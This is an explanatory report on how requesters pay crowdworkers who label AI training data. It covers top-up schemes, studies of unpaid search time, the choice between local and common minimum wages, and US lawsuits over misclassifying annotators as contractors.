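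Completion times from one study may not predict those in the next, either. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two studies on Prolific. The first paid $5 for an average of about 25 minutes' work, or $12 an hour. The second paid $4 for about 12 minutes, or $20 an hour. Everyone also received a bonus, which raised the rates to $14.40 and $22.50. These errors favoured the workers, but a requester with a fixed budget might have preferred to buy more labels.

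### Topping up pay afterwards

A top-up payment is a bonus that brings pay up to the wage floor once the requester knows how long the work took. Whiting and colleagues automated this for Mechanical Turk. The requester added one line of code to the task page, and the rest worked as follows:

1. The page asked workers how long the task had taken.
2. The software combined their answers into one estimate for that task.
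3. It multiplied the estimated time by the wage floor to find what the task should have paid.
4. If the reward was lower, it sent workers the difference as a bonus.

For example, if a task pays 50 cents and the combined estimate is three minutes, a floor of $15 an hour requires 75 cents, so each worker gets a 25-cent bonus. If the estimate is two minutes or less, nobody gets a bonus.

In the evaluation, this produced more accurate pay than the requesters' own estimates. Combining the answers also limits what one dishonest worker can gain, but it doesn't help if most workers overestimate, and Salminen and colleagues object that workers have a financial reason to do so. The requester also doesn't know the final bill in advance. Because the estimate is for the task and not the person, a slow worker may still earn less than the floor after the bonus.

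Fair Work can no longer run now that Mechanical Turk has closed, but Prolific has a similar system and times the work itself. It shows workers the intended hourly rate and the actual rate, based on the median completion time. If the actual rate falls below £6 or $8 an hour, the researcher has to raise it. In Prolific's example, a study pays £2 for an estimated 20 minutes but takes 40, so the rate falls from £6 an hour to £3. Bringing it back to £6 costs another £2 per person. Researchers have 22 days to correct the pay, and Prolific can suspend their accounts if they don't.

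The rule allows researchers who promise more than the minimum to pay much less than they advertised. If a researcher advertises $12 an hour and the work takes 40 percent longer than estimated, the rate falls to $8.57. Prolific recommends a top-up in such cases, but would require one here only if the work took more than 50 percent longer than estimated. Everyone also receives the same adjustment, so in the example above, somebody who took an hour would end up with £4, which is £2 below the minimum.

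Some of the error can come from the form researchers fill in. Prolific's *Study cost* says the estimate must be a whole number of minutes. A 90-second task that pays 30 cents earns a worker $12 an hour, but the form will show $18 if the researcher enters one minute or $9 if they enter two.

Researchers can promise to make up the full shortfall in pay when a task takes longer than estimated. Schroeder and colleagues recommended that workers spend 20 to 30 minutes on their labelling task, but it took 35 minutes on average. The researchers raised pay to $12 an hour where their estimate had been too low. If they had based the reward on 30 minutes, it would have been $6, and they would have had to add $1 per worker to cover 35 minutes.

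An individual top-up goes further by using each person's own time:

top-up = wage floor × hours worked − reward, if that is more than zero

Salminen and colleagues recommend this method, but their printed formula gives the hourly shortfall, not the amount owed. In their example, a worker receives $2 for half an hour when the floor is $8 an hour. The formula gives $4, which is the shortfall for a full hour. The worker should have earned $4 for the half hour and already has $2, so the requester owes $2. Sending $4 would bring the rate to $12 an hour.

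The calculation takes one column in a spreadsheet, but anyone below the floor can now earn more by leaving the page open. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, argue that few requesters have adopted time-based pay because it means trusting workers who have a reason to inflate their times. Salminen and colleagues suggest that, when paying by time, it might be better not to tell workers that time affects the reward. That would remove the temptation, but workers would have to choose a task without knowing what it pays, and they would probably find out about the rule when the first bonuses arrived.

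A more open approach is to announce the top-up, pay it automatically up to a limit and check longer times individually. With the lognormal times above, only about one worker in 70 would take more than three times the median, so a requester could ask each of them what happened.

### Limiting the time or paying for it

A requester can also try to reduce differences in time instead of correcting for them. Lim and colleagues asked 30 people on Prolific to identify the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but workers could take as long as they liked to answer. Average accuracy was 88.3 percent at 0.1 seconds, 97.8 percent at one second and 96.0 percent at 2.5 seconds. The researchers suggest that boredom may explain the drop at 2.5 seconds, but with ten people in each group, it could also be chance.

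Very short time limits can create extra work. Lim and colleagues combined the answers of three people at a time and kept a label only if at least two agreed. At 0.1 seconds, the labels they kept were 99.6 percent accurate, but only about 161 of the 250 photographs got one, compared with 212 at one second. The requester would have to pay more people to look at the unlabeled photographs.

The experiment supports a limit of about a second for simple photographs, but it provides little evidence on whether limits make pay more equal. Even at 2.5 seconds each, 250 photographs take only 10.4 minutes to view. The researchers had allowed up to 45 minutes for the whole study, including training, answering and a questionnaire, so the limit controlled less than a quarter of the time they were paying for. They studied accuracy and workers' experience, not the spread of hourly rates.

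Time limits are riskier for text. Two answers of 240 words each take nearly two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If they disappeared after two minutes, slower readers would have to judge an answer they hadn't finished. Their hourly pay might improve, but their labels would get worse, and the requester might reject their work. Lim and colleagues warn that limits on long documents would also make it harder to take breaks, and say that workers should always be paid for the work they've done when a task times out. They recommend letting people submit early, since four of the ten workers with the longest limit complained that the pace was too slow.

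A requester can also fix the time and let the number of items vary. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), workers typed out handwritten sentences until a five-minute timer ran out. They received $1 plus a bonus, and chose beforehand whether the bonus would be a flat sum or three cents per correct sentence. The highest flat bonus was $1.75, which made the total $2.75, or $33 an hour. Workers who chose a flat bonus knew their exact hourly rate before they started, and their pay didn't depend on how fast they typed. But the requester doesn't know how many sentences a worker will finish in five minutes, and the method works only if people can stop after any item, which rules out tasks like a 20-minute fact-check that is useless if stopped after five minutes.

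Plain hourly pay removes that restriction. Prolific's *Dynamic rewards* describes a version that pays workers for the time they spend actively working and is available only to a small group of research partners. The research platform records the time, and Prolific tells workers not to use Prolific's own clock to calculate their pay, so the payment is hard for them to check. They also lose the benefit of working quickly, because someone who finishes a 20-minute, £3 study in 15 minutes would receive £2.25 instead of £3.

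The main drawback of paying for exact time is that the requester's budget is uncertain. In the lognormal example, paying $12 an hour costs about $680 for 1,500 labels. If the median turns out to be two and a half minutes instead of two, the bill rises to $850. Under a piece rate based on the two-minute median, the workers would have lost that extra $170.

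## What do workers earn once unpaid time is counted?

Crowdworkers can earn less than the wage floor even when requesters time their tasks accurately, because much of what workers do is unpaid. They search for tasks, take qualification tests, open tasks that turn out to be unsuitable, and sometimes lose a task when its timer runs out. Someone who spends 45 minutes on tasks that pay $9 an hour and 15 minutes finding them earns $6.75 for the hour. That is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, even though every requester paid more than that rate for the time spent on its tasks.

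### Counting the hours

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the largest measurement of this gap. It uses logs of 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks from September 2014 to January 2017. The workers had installed a browser plugin that showed them what tasks paid per hour and recorded when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or returned it unfinished.

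The simplest way to count a worker's hours is to add up the time from accepting each task to submitting or returning it. The worker's hourly wage is their total rewards divided by those hours. Returned tasks add time but no money. By this count, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour.

The intervals between accepting and submitting tasks can overlap, because workers often accept several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. If someone accepts three one-minute tasks at once and does them one after another, the intervals last one, two and three minutes. They add up to six minutes for three minutes of work, which makes the wage look too low. Intervals also leave out the gaps between tasks, which makes the wage look too high.

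Hara and colleagues therefore also grouped tasks into sessions. In one version, a session contained only tasks that overlapped. In the other, a task also joined the session if the worker accepted it less than a minute after submitting the one before. They then calculated:

session wage = total rewards in the session ÷ time from first acceptance to last submission

For example, a worker might do two five-cent tasks that take a minute each, with a 30-second gap between them. Counting only the time on tasks, the worker earns 10 cents in two minutes, or $3 an hour. The whole session, including the gap, lasts two and a half minutes, which lowers the wage to $2.40 an hour. To get a worker's overall wage, the researchers averaged the wages from each session, giving longer sessions more weight.

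| How the hours are counted | Median worker | Median task or session |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each task | $1.77 | $2.54 |
| Sessions of overlapping tasks only | $2.11 | $3.18 |
| Sessions that include gaps under a minute | $1.99 | $1.77 |

The choice of method changes the median worker's wage by at most 34 cents, so "about $2 an hour" is a fair summary. The method matters much more for the median session, because each session counts once, whether it is a single short task or a whole afternoon. The $3.18 that the paper's introduction gives as the median without unpaid work is for groups of overlapping tasks, not workers, and still seems to include returned tasks. The difference between $1.77 and $3.18 therefore doesn't show how much unpaid time lowers a worker's wage.

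Half the workers logged about six hours or less, and the median worker earned $11.90 in total. The median hourly wage gives people who barely used the plugin as much weight as people who worked full time. Dividing all workers' combined earnings by their combined session hours gives heavy users more weight and produces about $2.50 an hour. Only 4.2 percent of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage. Hara and colleagues acknowledge that the most experienced workers may not have wanted the plugin, so the sample may have missed some high earners.

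The log records 98,202 hours on submitted tasks and 45,778 hours on returned tasks, which seem to account for most of the unpaid time. The figure for returned tasks is probably too high. The researchers removed the longest and shortest 5 percent of submitted tasks as unreliable but, judging by the task counts, kept every returned one. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean was over six minutes, so a small number of very long returns must make up most of the total. Workers had probably reserved some of these tasks and never started them. Task intervals also overlap. They add up to 143,981 hours, but workers had at least one task open for only 98,427 hours.

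The estimate of search time is probably too low. It comes to 4,603 hours between tasks, but only gaps of less than a minute count. If someone looked for work for ten minutes, the calculation treated that as a break between two sessions and left it out.

Workers lost little time directly to rejections. The outcome is known for under a third of the logged tasks, and requesters rejected 0.6 percent of those. Workers may have kept that rate low by returning tasks they were unsure about, which would also have left their time on those tasks unpaid.

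### How requesters could average $11.58

In the same log, requesters paid an average of $11.58 an hour. This average counts each requester once, however many tasks they posted. For example, if nine requesters each post one task at $12 an hour and a tenth requester posts 991 tasks at $2 an hour, the average requester pays $11 an hour. But if every task takes equally long, the average hour of work pays $2.09.

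Tasks in the real market were also spread unevenly across requesters. The median requester had six tasks in the log, and one had 405,709. About 4,500 requesters, roughly a quarter, paid more than the minimum wage, but most of them had fewer than ten tasks each. A few extremely high rates pulled up the average across requesters, while the median requester paid only $4.57 an hour. The calculation also left out returned tasks, so the time workers spent on them didn't lower any requester's rate.

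A researcher who pays well for a few hundred labels therefore does little for anyone's average wage. But the $2 figure doesn't describe every kind of task. Hara and colleagues sorted some of the tasks by type and found a median of $8.94 an hour for "interpretation and analysis", which included rating articles, images and products. That category is the closest to judging a model's answers. Two very large groups of transcription tasks, at $1.24 and $1.13 an hour, pulled the overall figure down. The rates by type exclude time spent searching for tasks, so someone who only did rating tasks would still have averaged less than $8.94 an hour over a whole day.

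### A quarter or a third of the time?

Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, also measured the time workers spent searching for tasks. They recruited 100 workers through a task on Mechanical Turk and mailing lists from earlier studies. The workers used a plugin for a week and completed 40,903 tasks. The plugin recorded activity on task pages and on the rest of the Mechanical Turk site, including searching, messaging requesters and checking earnings. It didn't count breaks or reading instructions as either paid or unpaid work, and it couldn't record time spent on workers' forums, so the researchers regard their estimate of unpaid time as a minimum.

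Toxtli and colleagues report median pay of $3.76 an hour for time spent on tasks and $2.83 once unpaid time was included. Workers spent 33 percent of their total time, paid and unpaid, on unpaid work, which is consistent with the daily medians of 67 paid minutes and 33 unpaid minutes.

The two wages, $3.76 and $2.83, don't fit that definition. If a third of all time were unpaid, $3.76 would fall to $2.52 (3.76 × 0.67). A drop to $2.83 means 33 unpaid minutes for every 100 paid ones (3.76 ÷ 1.33 = 2.83), so about a quarter of the total time is unpaid.

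One possible reason is that the researchers took each median separately. The worker with the median wage needn't also have the median amount of unpaid time, and medians from this study don't combine well. For example, dividing median daily earnings of $8.07 by the median of 67 minutes gives $7.23 an hour, nearly twice the reported median wage. But 3.76 ÷ 1.33 matches so exactly that the researchers may have applied the 33 percent to paid time by mistake.

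The unpaid time may also be longer than in either version. Before the study, workers guessed they spent two hours a day on it. The paper compares these guesses with measured times for groups of workers, sorted by how they felt about their unpaid time. The groups' measured medians range from 56 minutes to 2 hours 23 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with an overall median of 33 minutes.

Tasks timed out for 37 percent of workers, who lost a median of 4.5 minutes a day this way, the most for any type of unpaid time among the workers affected by it. Those who lost the most time to timeouts tended to have accepted more tasks at once than they could reach before the timers ran out. Returning tasks was more common, at 92 percent of workers, and took a median of 4.2 minutes.

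New or less established workers probably lose more time to unpaid work. Workers with Amazon's Masters status had a median of 24 unpaid minutes for 97 paid minutes, while the others had 43 for 58. Only 21 of the 100 workers were Masters, and the study can't show whether experience reduced their searching or Amazon's selection gave them access to better tasks.

### The work needed to qualify

Workers often needed thousands of approved submissions to get better tasks, because requesters could set a minimum, commonly 5,000. Kummerfeld's *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that this can undermine a fair wage. If most well-paying requesters accept only experienced workers, newcomers have to do a lot of badly paid work first.

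Kummerfeld estimates that workers took about 2.25 months to get 5,000 approvals. This is a rough figure, the median of a handful of Reddit reports that ranged from a month to a year. The paper's abstract describes this as "full time effort", but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, which gives about 195 hours, or 140 seconds per task. Submitted tasks in the log collected by Hara and colleagues took an average of 117 seconds, so 5,000 would take 162 hours, which is roughly consistent with Kummerfeld's estimate.

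At $2 an hour, 195 hours would earn $390, about $1,020 less than the federal minimum wage for the same hours. This time was low-paid rather than strictly unpaid. The shortfall was like an entry fee, so it mattered less to somebody who stayed for years than to somebody who left after six months.

The restriction may also have been stricter than necessary. Kummerfeld gave two language tasks to workers with different numbers of approvals, in 15 groups of about 15 people each. A threshold of 2,500 approvals worked without much loss of quality, and whether a lower one was enough depended on the task. Kummerfeld prefers a short paid task open to almost anyone, after which the requester invites those who did well to the main study.

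### Correcting the price

Suppose a worker spends one hour on tasks and a further *u* hours on unpaid work. They receive one hour's pay for 1 + *u* hours, so:

wage over all hours = task rate ÷ (1 + unpaid hours per paid hour)

The task rate is what the work pays per hour spent on tasks. Turning the formula round gives the rate a requester has to offer:

task rate needed = wage floor × (1 + unpaid hours per paid hour)

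If workers spend one unpaid hour for every three paid, a wage floor of $15 an hour requires a task rate of $20 an hour (15 × 4/3). A two-minute comparison then costs 67 cents instead of 50, and 1,500 comparisons cost $1,000 instead of $750, before fees.

Studies often report unpaid time as a share of all time, which needs converting first:

unpaid hours per paid hour = unpaid share ÷ (1 − unpaid share)

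If a third of workers' total time is unpaid, they spend half an hour unpaid for each paid hour. To average $15 an hour, they need a paid rate of $22.50. Counting only a third of an hour unpaid for each paid hour would wrongly set the rate at $20.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 14.8 paid and 7.8 unpaid hours a week. The table compares this ratio with those from Toxtli and colleagues.

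| Basis for the estimate | Unpaid hours per paid hour | Task rate needed for $15 | What a $9 task rate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxtli and colleagues, Masters | 0.25 | $18.71 | $7.21 |
| Toxtli and colleagues, from the two wages | 0.33 | $19.93 | $6.77 |
| Toxtli and colleagues, from the daily times | 0.49 | $22.39 | $6.03 |
| Global South study | 0.53 | $22.91 | $5.89 |
| Toxtli and colleagues, workers without Masters status | 0.74 | $26.12 | $5.17 |

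In every row, a task rate of $9 an hour leaves the worker below $7.25. No single ratio suits everyone, but one unpaid hour for every three paid is a cautious choice because it is near the low end. Requesters who already pay for time spent on instructions or a qualification test should count that time as paid, or they will pay for it twice.

### Who should pay for the search?

A requester could fairly object to paying for time workers spend looking for other requesters' tasks. A worker might search through bad listings for two hours before doing one two-minute comparison, and the requester who posted that comparison didn't cause the long search. Higher pay may also attract more workers to the same tasks, which would lengthen everyone's search.

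The correction charges each requester for a share of workers' search time, in proportion to the work they buy. With one unpaid hour for every three paid, it adds 40 seconds of pay to a two-minute task. If every requester paid this, the payments would cover the search time exactly once. If only one does, workers still earn too little overall, but that requester has paid their share.

Self-employed people normally cover unpaid time through their prices. A plumber's hourly charge, for example, has to cover the drive between jobs and quotes that customers turn down. Crowdworkers can't do this because requesters set the prices. That seems a good enough reason for requesters to include an ordinary allowance for search time in what they pay, even though they can't measure it exactly. Platforms could do more to shorten the search. Toxtli and colleagues suggest that platforms match workers to tasks,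 or pay workers for time spent searching and reading requesters' messages.

The case is much clearer for time lost because of the requester's own task. If workers fail a screening test, hit a page that doesn't load or run out of time because the limit was too short, the requester is responsible and can often count the cases. Many workers can be affected even in a careful study. In one of Kummerfeld's two tasks, which aimed to pay $12 an hour for three minutes' work, 216 people finished the task and 657 opened it but returned it. If those 657 had spent just one minute each, their unpaid time would have roughly equalled the paid time for that task.

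Requesters can also reduce the share of time workers spend searching by offering more work at once. If finding a task and qualifying for it takes five minutes, that is two and a half times as long as a single two-minute comparison, but it adds only 8 percent to an hour-long batch.

### What AI data workers earn now

Mechanical Turk has closed, so these ratios come from a market that no longer exists. The recent evidence covers newer companies and work closer to judging model outputs, but most of it is reported by workers or companies, whereas the older studies timed the work.

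The most detailed recent source on unpaid time is a survey by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with complaints are more likely to see and answer such a survey, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates for all American data workers. The sample also consisted mostly of employees of contracting firms, and only about a fifth were independent contractors.

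Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits three hours unpaid earns $13.59 an hour overall, or $11.76 if the unpaid wait is eight hours.

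Independent contractors reported a higher median rate of $20.50, though only 21 of them gave a usable figure. Fifty-six percent of contractors said their training was unpaid, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. Across the whole sample, 53 percent said the tests they took to qualify for work were unpaid. One worker described passing such a test and then getting no work.

The survey also asked whether people had ever worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included. Only 22 had, and 16 of them (73 percent) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. This group is too small to show how common such low pay is, and it may be skewed because people who suspect they earn too little have more reason to do the calculation.

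The interviews show how an hourly wage can turn into a piece rate. A worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, said that spending ten minutes on a video with an estimated time of five minutes earned only five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, the rate two Telus workers reported, that works out to $7 per hour worked. A former worker on Outlier, another data platform, described having two hours to make an AI model give a bad answer, and getting nothing if it didn't. A requester who pays only for successful attacks on a model should include time spent on failed attempts when calculating the hourly rate.

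Oxford Economics (2025), in a report published by the data company Scale AI, found that 94 percent of the American annotators it surveyed had other professional or academic activities. In the union's survey, 45 percent relied entirely on their data job. The questions weren't identical, but the surveys seem to have reached different groups, and the contrast shows how much the results depend on who answers. Losing the same unpaid afternoon matters less to a lawyer with a salary than to someone with no other income.

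International evidence is less precise about hours. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) rated 16 platforms for remote work, including data annotation services. Only four could show that their workers consistently earned at least the local minimum wage after costs, according to HRreview. Of the other 12, some provided no evidence and others paid below the minimum for certain tasks, according to Allwork.Space's *Report finds widespread worker exploitation in online gig economy* (2025). Nearly a third of the workers Fairwork surveyed said they had gone unpaid for completed work. This is compatible with Mechanical Turk's low rejection rate of 0.6 percent, because a worker who does 1,000 tasks at that rate can expect six rejections.

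WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* found that women who labelled data in Kenya earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or outsourcing firm in the month before the survey, while men earned 26,107 (around $200). Only two in ten men and none of the women earned what WageIndicator estimates a self-employed worker needs to cover work costs and living expenses. The monthly figures aren't adjusted for hours, so they can't show whether workers earned little because of low rates, unpaid waiting or a shortage of work.

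Better measurements are possible. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), a study of how much people on Prolific choose to work, collected data on their screen time and compared their reported earnings with validated earnings. A similar study of AI data platforms could also count time spent waiting and searching for tasks.

Some AI companies now set a minimum hourly rate for their suppliers. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. If that minimum covers only time on tasks, someone paid the minimum who works one unpaid hour for every three paid hours earns $12 per hour worked.

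## Which minimum wage should be the floor, and when does the law require one?

Requesters who report paying "the minimum wage" may be paying anywhere from about 55 cents to $16.90 an hour, depending on which jurisdiction's minimum they use. The law seldom requires a particular one, because it sets no minimum for most crowdworkers.

### The candidate floors

Researchers often compare what they pay crowdworkers with the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, as Merrill and Srivastava did. That minimum last rose in 2009 and would be roughly $11 today if it had kept up with prices. Many states also require more. California's minimum is $16.90 in 2026. A Californian company that pays crowdworkers $7.25 can accurately report paying the federal minimum, but it couldn't legally pay its own employees in the state that little.

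Using the requester's local minimum wage closes this gap. The company would owe a crowdworker the same $16.90 it would owe a local employee. The argument for this rule is that crowdworkers mostly work for money, and some depend on it. In a 2015 survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, 38 percent of 573 American Mechanical Turk workers called crowdwork their main source of income. Under platforms' terms, crowdworkers lack the protection that employees have, and a requester who follows this rule voluntarily restores part of it.

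NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a similar rule. Its author checklist sets the floor at the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". That probably means the requester's country, although "data collector" could also describe a worker who gathers data. The rule refers to a country, not a state or city, so the Californian company could still cite $7.25. The floor could also be very low for a requester in a poor country. A laboratory in Kyiv could pay an American worker Ukraine's minimum wage, which is little more than a dollar an hour.

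Fairwork uses the worker's local minimum instead. Its principles for remote platform work require pay to reach the legal minimum where the worker is, even if the worker is self-employed. For piece rates, at least 85 percent of a platform's workers have to reach it. Fairwork allows for the other 15 percent because some of the time between starting and submitting a task may not be work. It also gives a formula for a fair price, adapted from British government guidance:

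fair price per item = local minimum wage × 1.2 ÷ average items completed per hour

The extra 20 percent is for less experienced workers, who take longer, but it doesn't guarantee that 85 percent of workers will reach the minimum. With the lognormal times used earlier (a σ of 0.5), a price based on 1.2 times the mean time would leave about 27 percent of workers below the minimum if each did one item.

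Platforms can set their own wage floor, as Prolific does. Its minimum of $8 an hour is slightly above the US federal minimum, but its £6 minimum is less than half the UK's legal minimum for people aged 21 and over, which has been £12.71 since April 2026. The £9 that Prolific recommends is still 29 percent below the UK minimum.

A living wage is based on what people need to spend, not on what the law requires. In October 2025, Britain's Living Wage Foundation put it at £13.45 an hour, or £14.80 in London. Any such figure assumes full-time work and a particular mix of households, since a parent of two needs more than a single person. Someone who can find only ten hours a week on a platform would earn £134.50, which isn't enough to live on, even if every requester paid £13.45 an hour.

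Requesters can also ask workers what the floor should be. Mechanical Turk workers who helped write guidelines for academic requesters asked for at least a minimum wage. Whiting and colleagues surveyed 101 workers and considered other ways of setting the floor, but built their Fair Work software around a single rate of $15 an hour. A single rate suits automatic top-ups because the software can calculate them without data on where each worker lives or how many people they support.

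Workers know their own costs, but a requester who surveys them still has to turn many answers into one rate. If the requester asks for the lowest rate each worker would accept and pays the median, about half will be offered less than they said they would accept. The survey also misses people who have already left the platform because it pays too little, which may make the answers too low.

Workers' existing earnings are a poor guide for setting the floor. A survey in 2008 and 2009 found that Mechanical Turk workers earned less than $2 an hour on average, and other researchers cited that to justify paying about the same. The researchers who ran the survey eventually asked others to stop citing the figure.

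### One item in three countries

The choice of floor matters most when requesters hire people in countries with low wages. *CROSSNEWS-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) describes a project run from Munich in which workers on Toloka, a crowdwork platform, compared pairs of news articles. One article in each pair was in Ukrainian, and the other was in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian or English. Workers judged whether the two matched on who, what, where and when, and explained part of their answer in writing. They had AI-written summaries to help them and could report any that contained invented details.

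The researchers wanted to balance fair wages against a limited grant, and used Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour, as their benchmark. They paid 26 cents for each accepted item. Items took 9.06 minutes on average, so the rate was $1.72 an hour, 54 percent above the benchmark.

Workers still received 15 cents for a rejected item, or 99 cents an hour, if their answers failed the check against other workers' answers but their written comments were sound. That rate is below Ukraine's minimum, and these payments seem to have been common. The spending figures imply about 870 of them and 1,250 accepted items, for an average of 22 cents per paid item, or $1.44 an hour. Workers also completed unpaid training before a paid exam. If they spent one unpaid hour for every three paid, the average would fall to $1.08 an hour, slightly below the benchmark.

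The price for accepted work, 26 cents an item, passes Fairwork's formula. A worker who spends 9.06 minutes on each item completes 6.62 an hour, so a fair price at Ukraine's minimum wage is 1.12 × 1.2 ÷ 6.62, or 20 cents. But Dementieva and colleagues selected workers by language, and someone fluent in Ukrainian and Polish might well live in Poland, where the minimum wage is more than $8 an hour. By Fairwork's standard, 26 cents would be far too little for that person.

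Suppose people in the United States, Kenya and Ukraine could all do this item, and each took 9.06 minutes. Kenya sets its minimum wages by occupation and area. The November 2024 rate for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 16,100 shillings a month before housing allowance, or roughly 55 cents an hour for a 52-hour week. The table shows what 1,500 labels, three for each of the dataset's 500 pairs, would cost at each wage floor. It excludes platform fees and unpaid time, and converts Germany's 2026 minimum of €13.90 at $1.15 to the euro.

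| Floor | Hourly rate | Price per item | Cost of 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, general labourer in Nairobi | $0.55 | $0.08 | $125 |
| Ukraine, as used for the dataset | $1.12 | $0.17 | $254 |
| US federal minimum | $7.25 | $1.09 | $1,642 |
| Prolific's minimum | $8.00 | $1.21 | $1,812 |
| Prolific's recommended rate | $12.00 | $1.81 | $2,718 |
| Fair Work's single rate | $15.00 | $2.27 | $3,398 |
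| Germany | $16.00 | $2.42 | $3,624 |
| California | $16.90 | $2.55 | $3,828 |

If each worker receives their own national minimum, the American earns $1.09, the Ukrainian 17 cents and the Kenyan 8 cents for the same judgement. A flat 26 cents, the amount paid in the real project, would be about three times the Kenyan minimum and less than a quarter of the US one.

The Munich team spent about $459 on labels, excluding the exam, to cover 500 pairs of articles three times each. At Germany's minimum wage, each label would have cost $2.42, and the same money would have bought about 190 labels, enough to cover 63 pairs three times each.

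### Equal pay or local rates?

The argument for equal pay is that a correct label is worth the same to the researcher wherever the worker lives. When a Kenyan gets 8 cents per label and an American gets $1.09 for the same work, the requester saves the difference. Local floors also give requesters a reason to move work to places with the lowest legal minimums. In the example, moving all 1,500 labels from the United States to Kenya saves $1,517, and the requester can still report that everybody earned the minimum wage.

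However, equal pay could take work away from people in poorer countries. If every label costs $2.27, requesters have little reason to hire abroad. A Kenyan who would happily have worked for 50 cents an item might lose the work to an American with better alternatives and earn nothing.

This objection is stronger when the requester can easily replace the worker. It is strong for comparing two chatbot answers in simple English, which people in many countries can do. It is weaker for the news dataset, because few Americans can read both Ukrainian and Polish. Higher pay there would mainly have meant fewer labels, with the existing workers sharing the same budget for fewer hours. That is a loss for someone who wants more work, but it isn't the same as losing the work to another country.

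One argument for local rates is that a dollar buys more in some places than in others, so the same pay doesn't give people the same standard of living. Pay that is very high by local standards could also draw a teacher or nurse away from work their neighbours need, or encourage people elsewhere to fake their location. Local minimums at least come from governments that know something about local wages and prices.

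But prices don't explain the whole gap between minimum wages. If a dollar bought three times as much in Ukraine as in the United States, a Ukrainian would need $2.42 an hour to buy what an American can buy with $7.25. A requester who adjusted only for prices would therefore pay more than twice Ukraine's $1.12 minimum and 40 percent more than the project's $1.72. Some costs, such as a laptop, also don't fall with local prices.

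A contractor paid the minimum wage is also usually worse off than an employee paid the same rate. Contractors generally have no paid leave or sick pay, and they cover their own expenses. American contractors pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare taxes, which employees split with their employer, so they need about $7.80 an hour to keep as much after these taxes as an employee keeps from $7.25.

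A requester can combine the two approaches:

wage floor = the worker's local minimum or a common minimum, whichever is higher

With a common minimum of $8, the Kenyan and the Ukrainian would earn $8 an hour and a Californian $16.90. This prevents a requester from paying 8 cents for the label or paying an American Ukraine's minimum. It limits the saving from hiring where labour is cheapest but doesn't eliminate it, since the Californian still costs more than twice as much. On a platform that shows one price per task, the requester can post a separate version for each place or set a single price high enough for the most expensive place it recruits from.

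The combined rule is the most defensible of these floors when the requester can afford it. The worker's local minimum wage is better treated as a lower limit than as proof of fair pay, especially when a rich institution benefits from the work. The choice of floor matters less for studies that recruit only in rich countries, where around $17 an hour, before accounting for unpaid time, would satisfy most of the floors in the table. Whether requesters owe any floor to people who willingly accept less is a separate moral question.

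### Why US law misses most crowdworkers

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, entitles employees to a minimum wage and overtime pay but doesn't cover independent contractors. Employers may pay employees by the item as long as their pay averages at least $7.25 an hour over the week, counting all hours worked. California also requires employers who use piece rates to pay separately for rest breaks and for working time that produces no pieces. If crowdworkers were employees, much of the unpaid time described earlier would be a legal problem for the requester or platform.

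Under federal law, courts decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor by looking at the "economic reality" of the relationship, meaning whether the worker depends on a company for work or runs an independent business. A contract that calls the worker a contractor isn't decisive. Courts consider, among other things, how much control the company has, whether workers can make a profit through their own decisions, how permanent the relationship is and whether the work is central to the company's business.

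Crowdworkers resemble contractors in that they choose their hours and tasks and can work for many requesters. But they usually can't negotiate prices or build up their own clients, and a platform can cut off their income by closing their account, which makes them more like employees. A court is very unlikely to treat a researcher as the employer of 300 strangers who each spend 20 minutes on a survey. A data company that trains people, assigns them to projects and monitors them for months is much more likely to count as their employer.

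California's test is harder for companies to pass. A worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that sells annotations would struggle to show that annotation is outside its usual business, which may help explain why several of the lawsuits over AI data work began in California.

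Clarkson Law Firm says California law entitles employees, but not contractors, to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of business expenses. The firm has an interest in the question because it filed class actions against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025.

The complaints also concern how platforms calculate hourly pay. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes the case of Steve McKinney, who had worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training chatbots. The complaint alleges that the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or refuse payment when a project took longer than its time limit. If a worker earned $25 for the first hour and nothing after that, their average hourly pay would fall below California's current minimum wage after about 89 minutes.

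Scale AI later settled for $12.5 million, according to the law firm King & Siegel's blog post *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A settlement doesn't establish that annotators are employees, so other companies can continue to call them contractors without contradicting a ruling.

Surge AI faces similar claims in a proposed class action. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of deliberately misclassifying people who improve AI models' responses for clients including Meta and OpenAI. The plaintiffs say this denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, and saved the company a lot of money.

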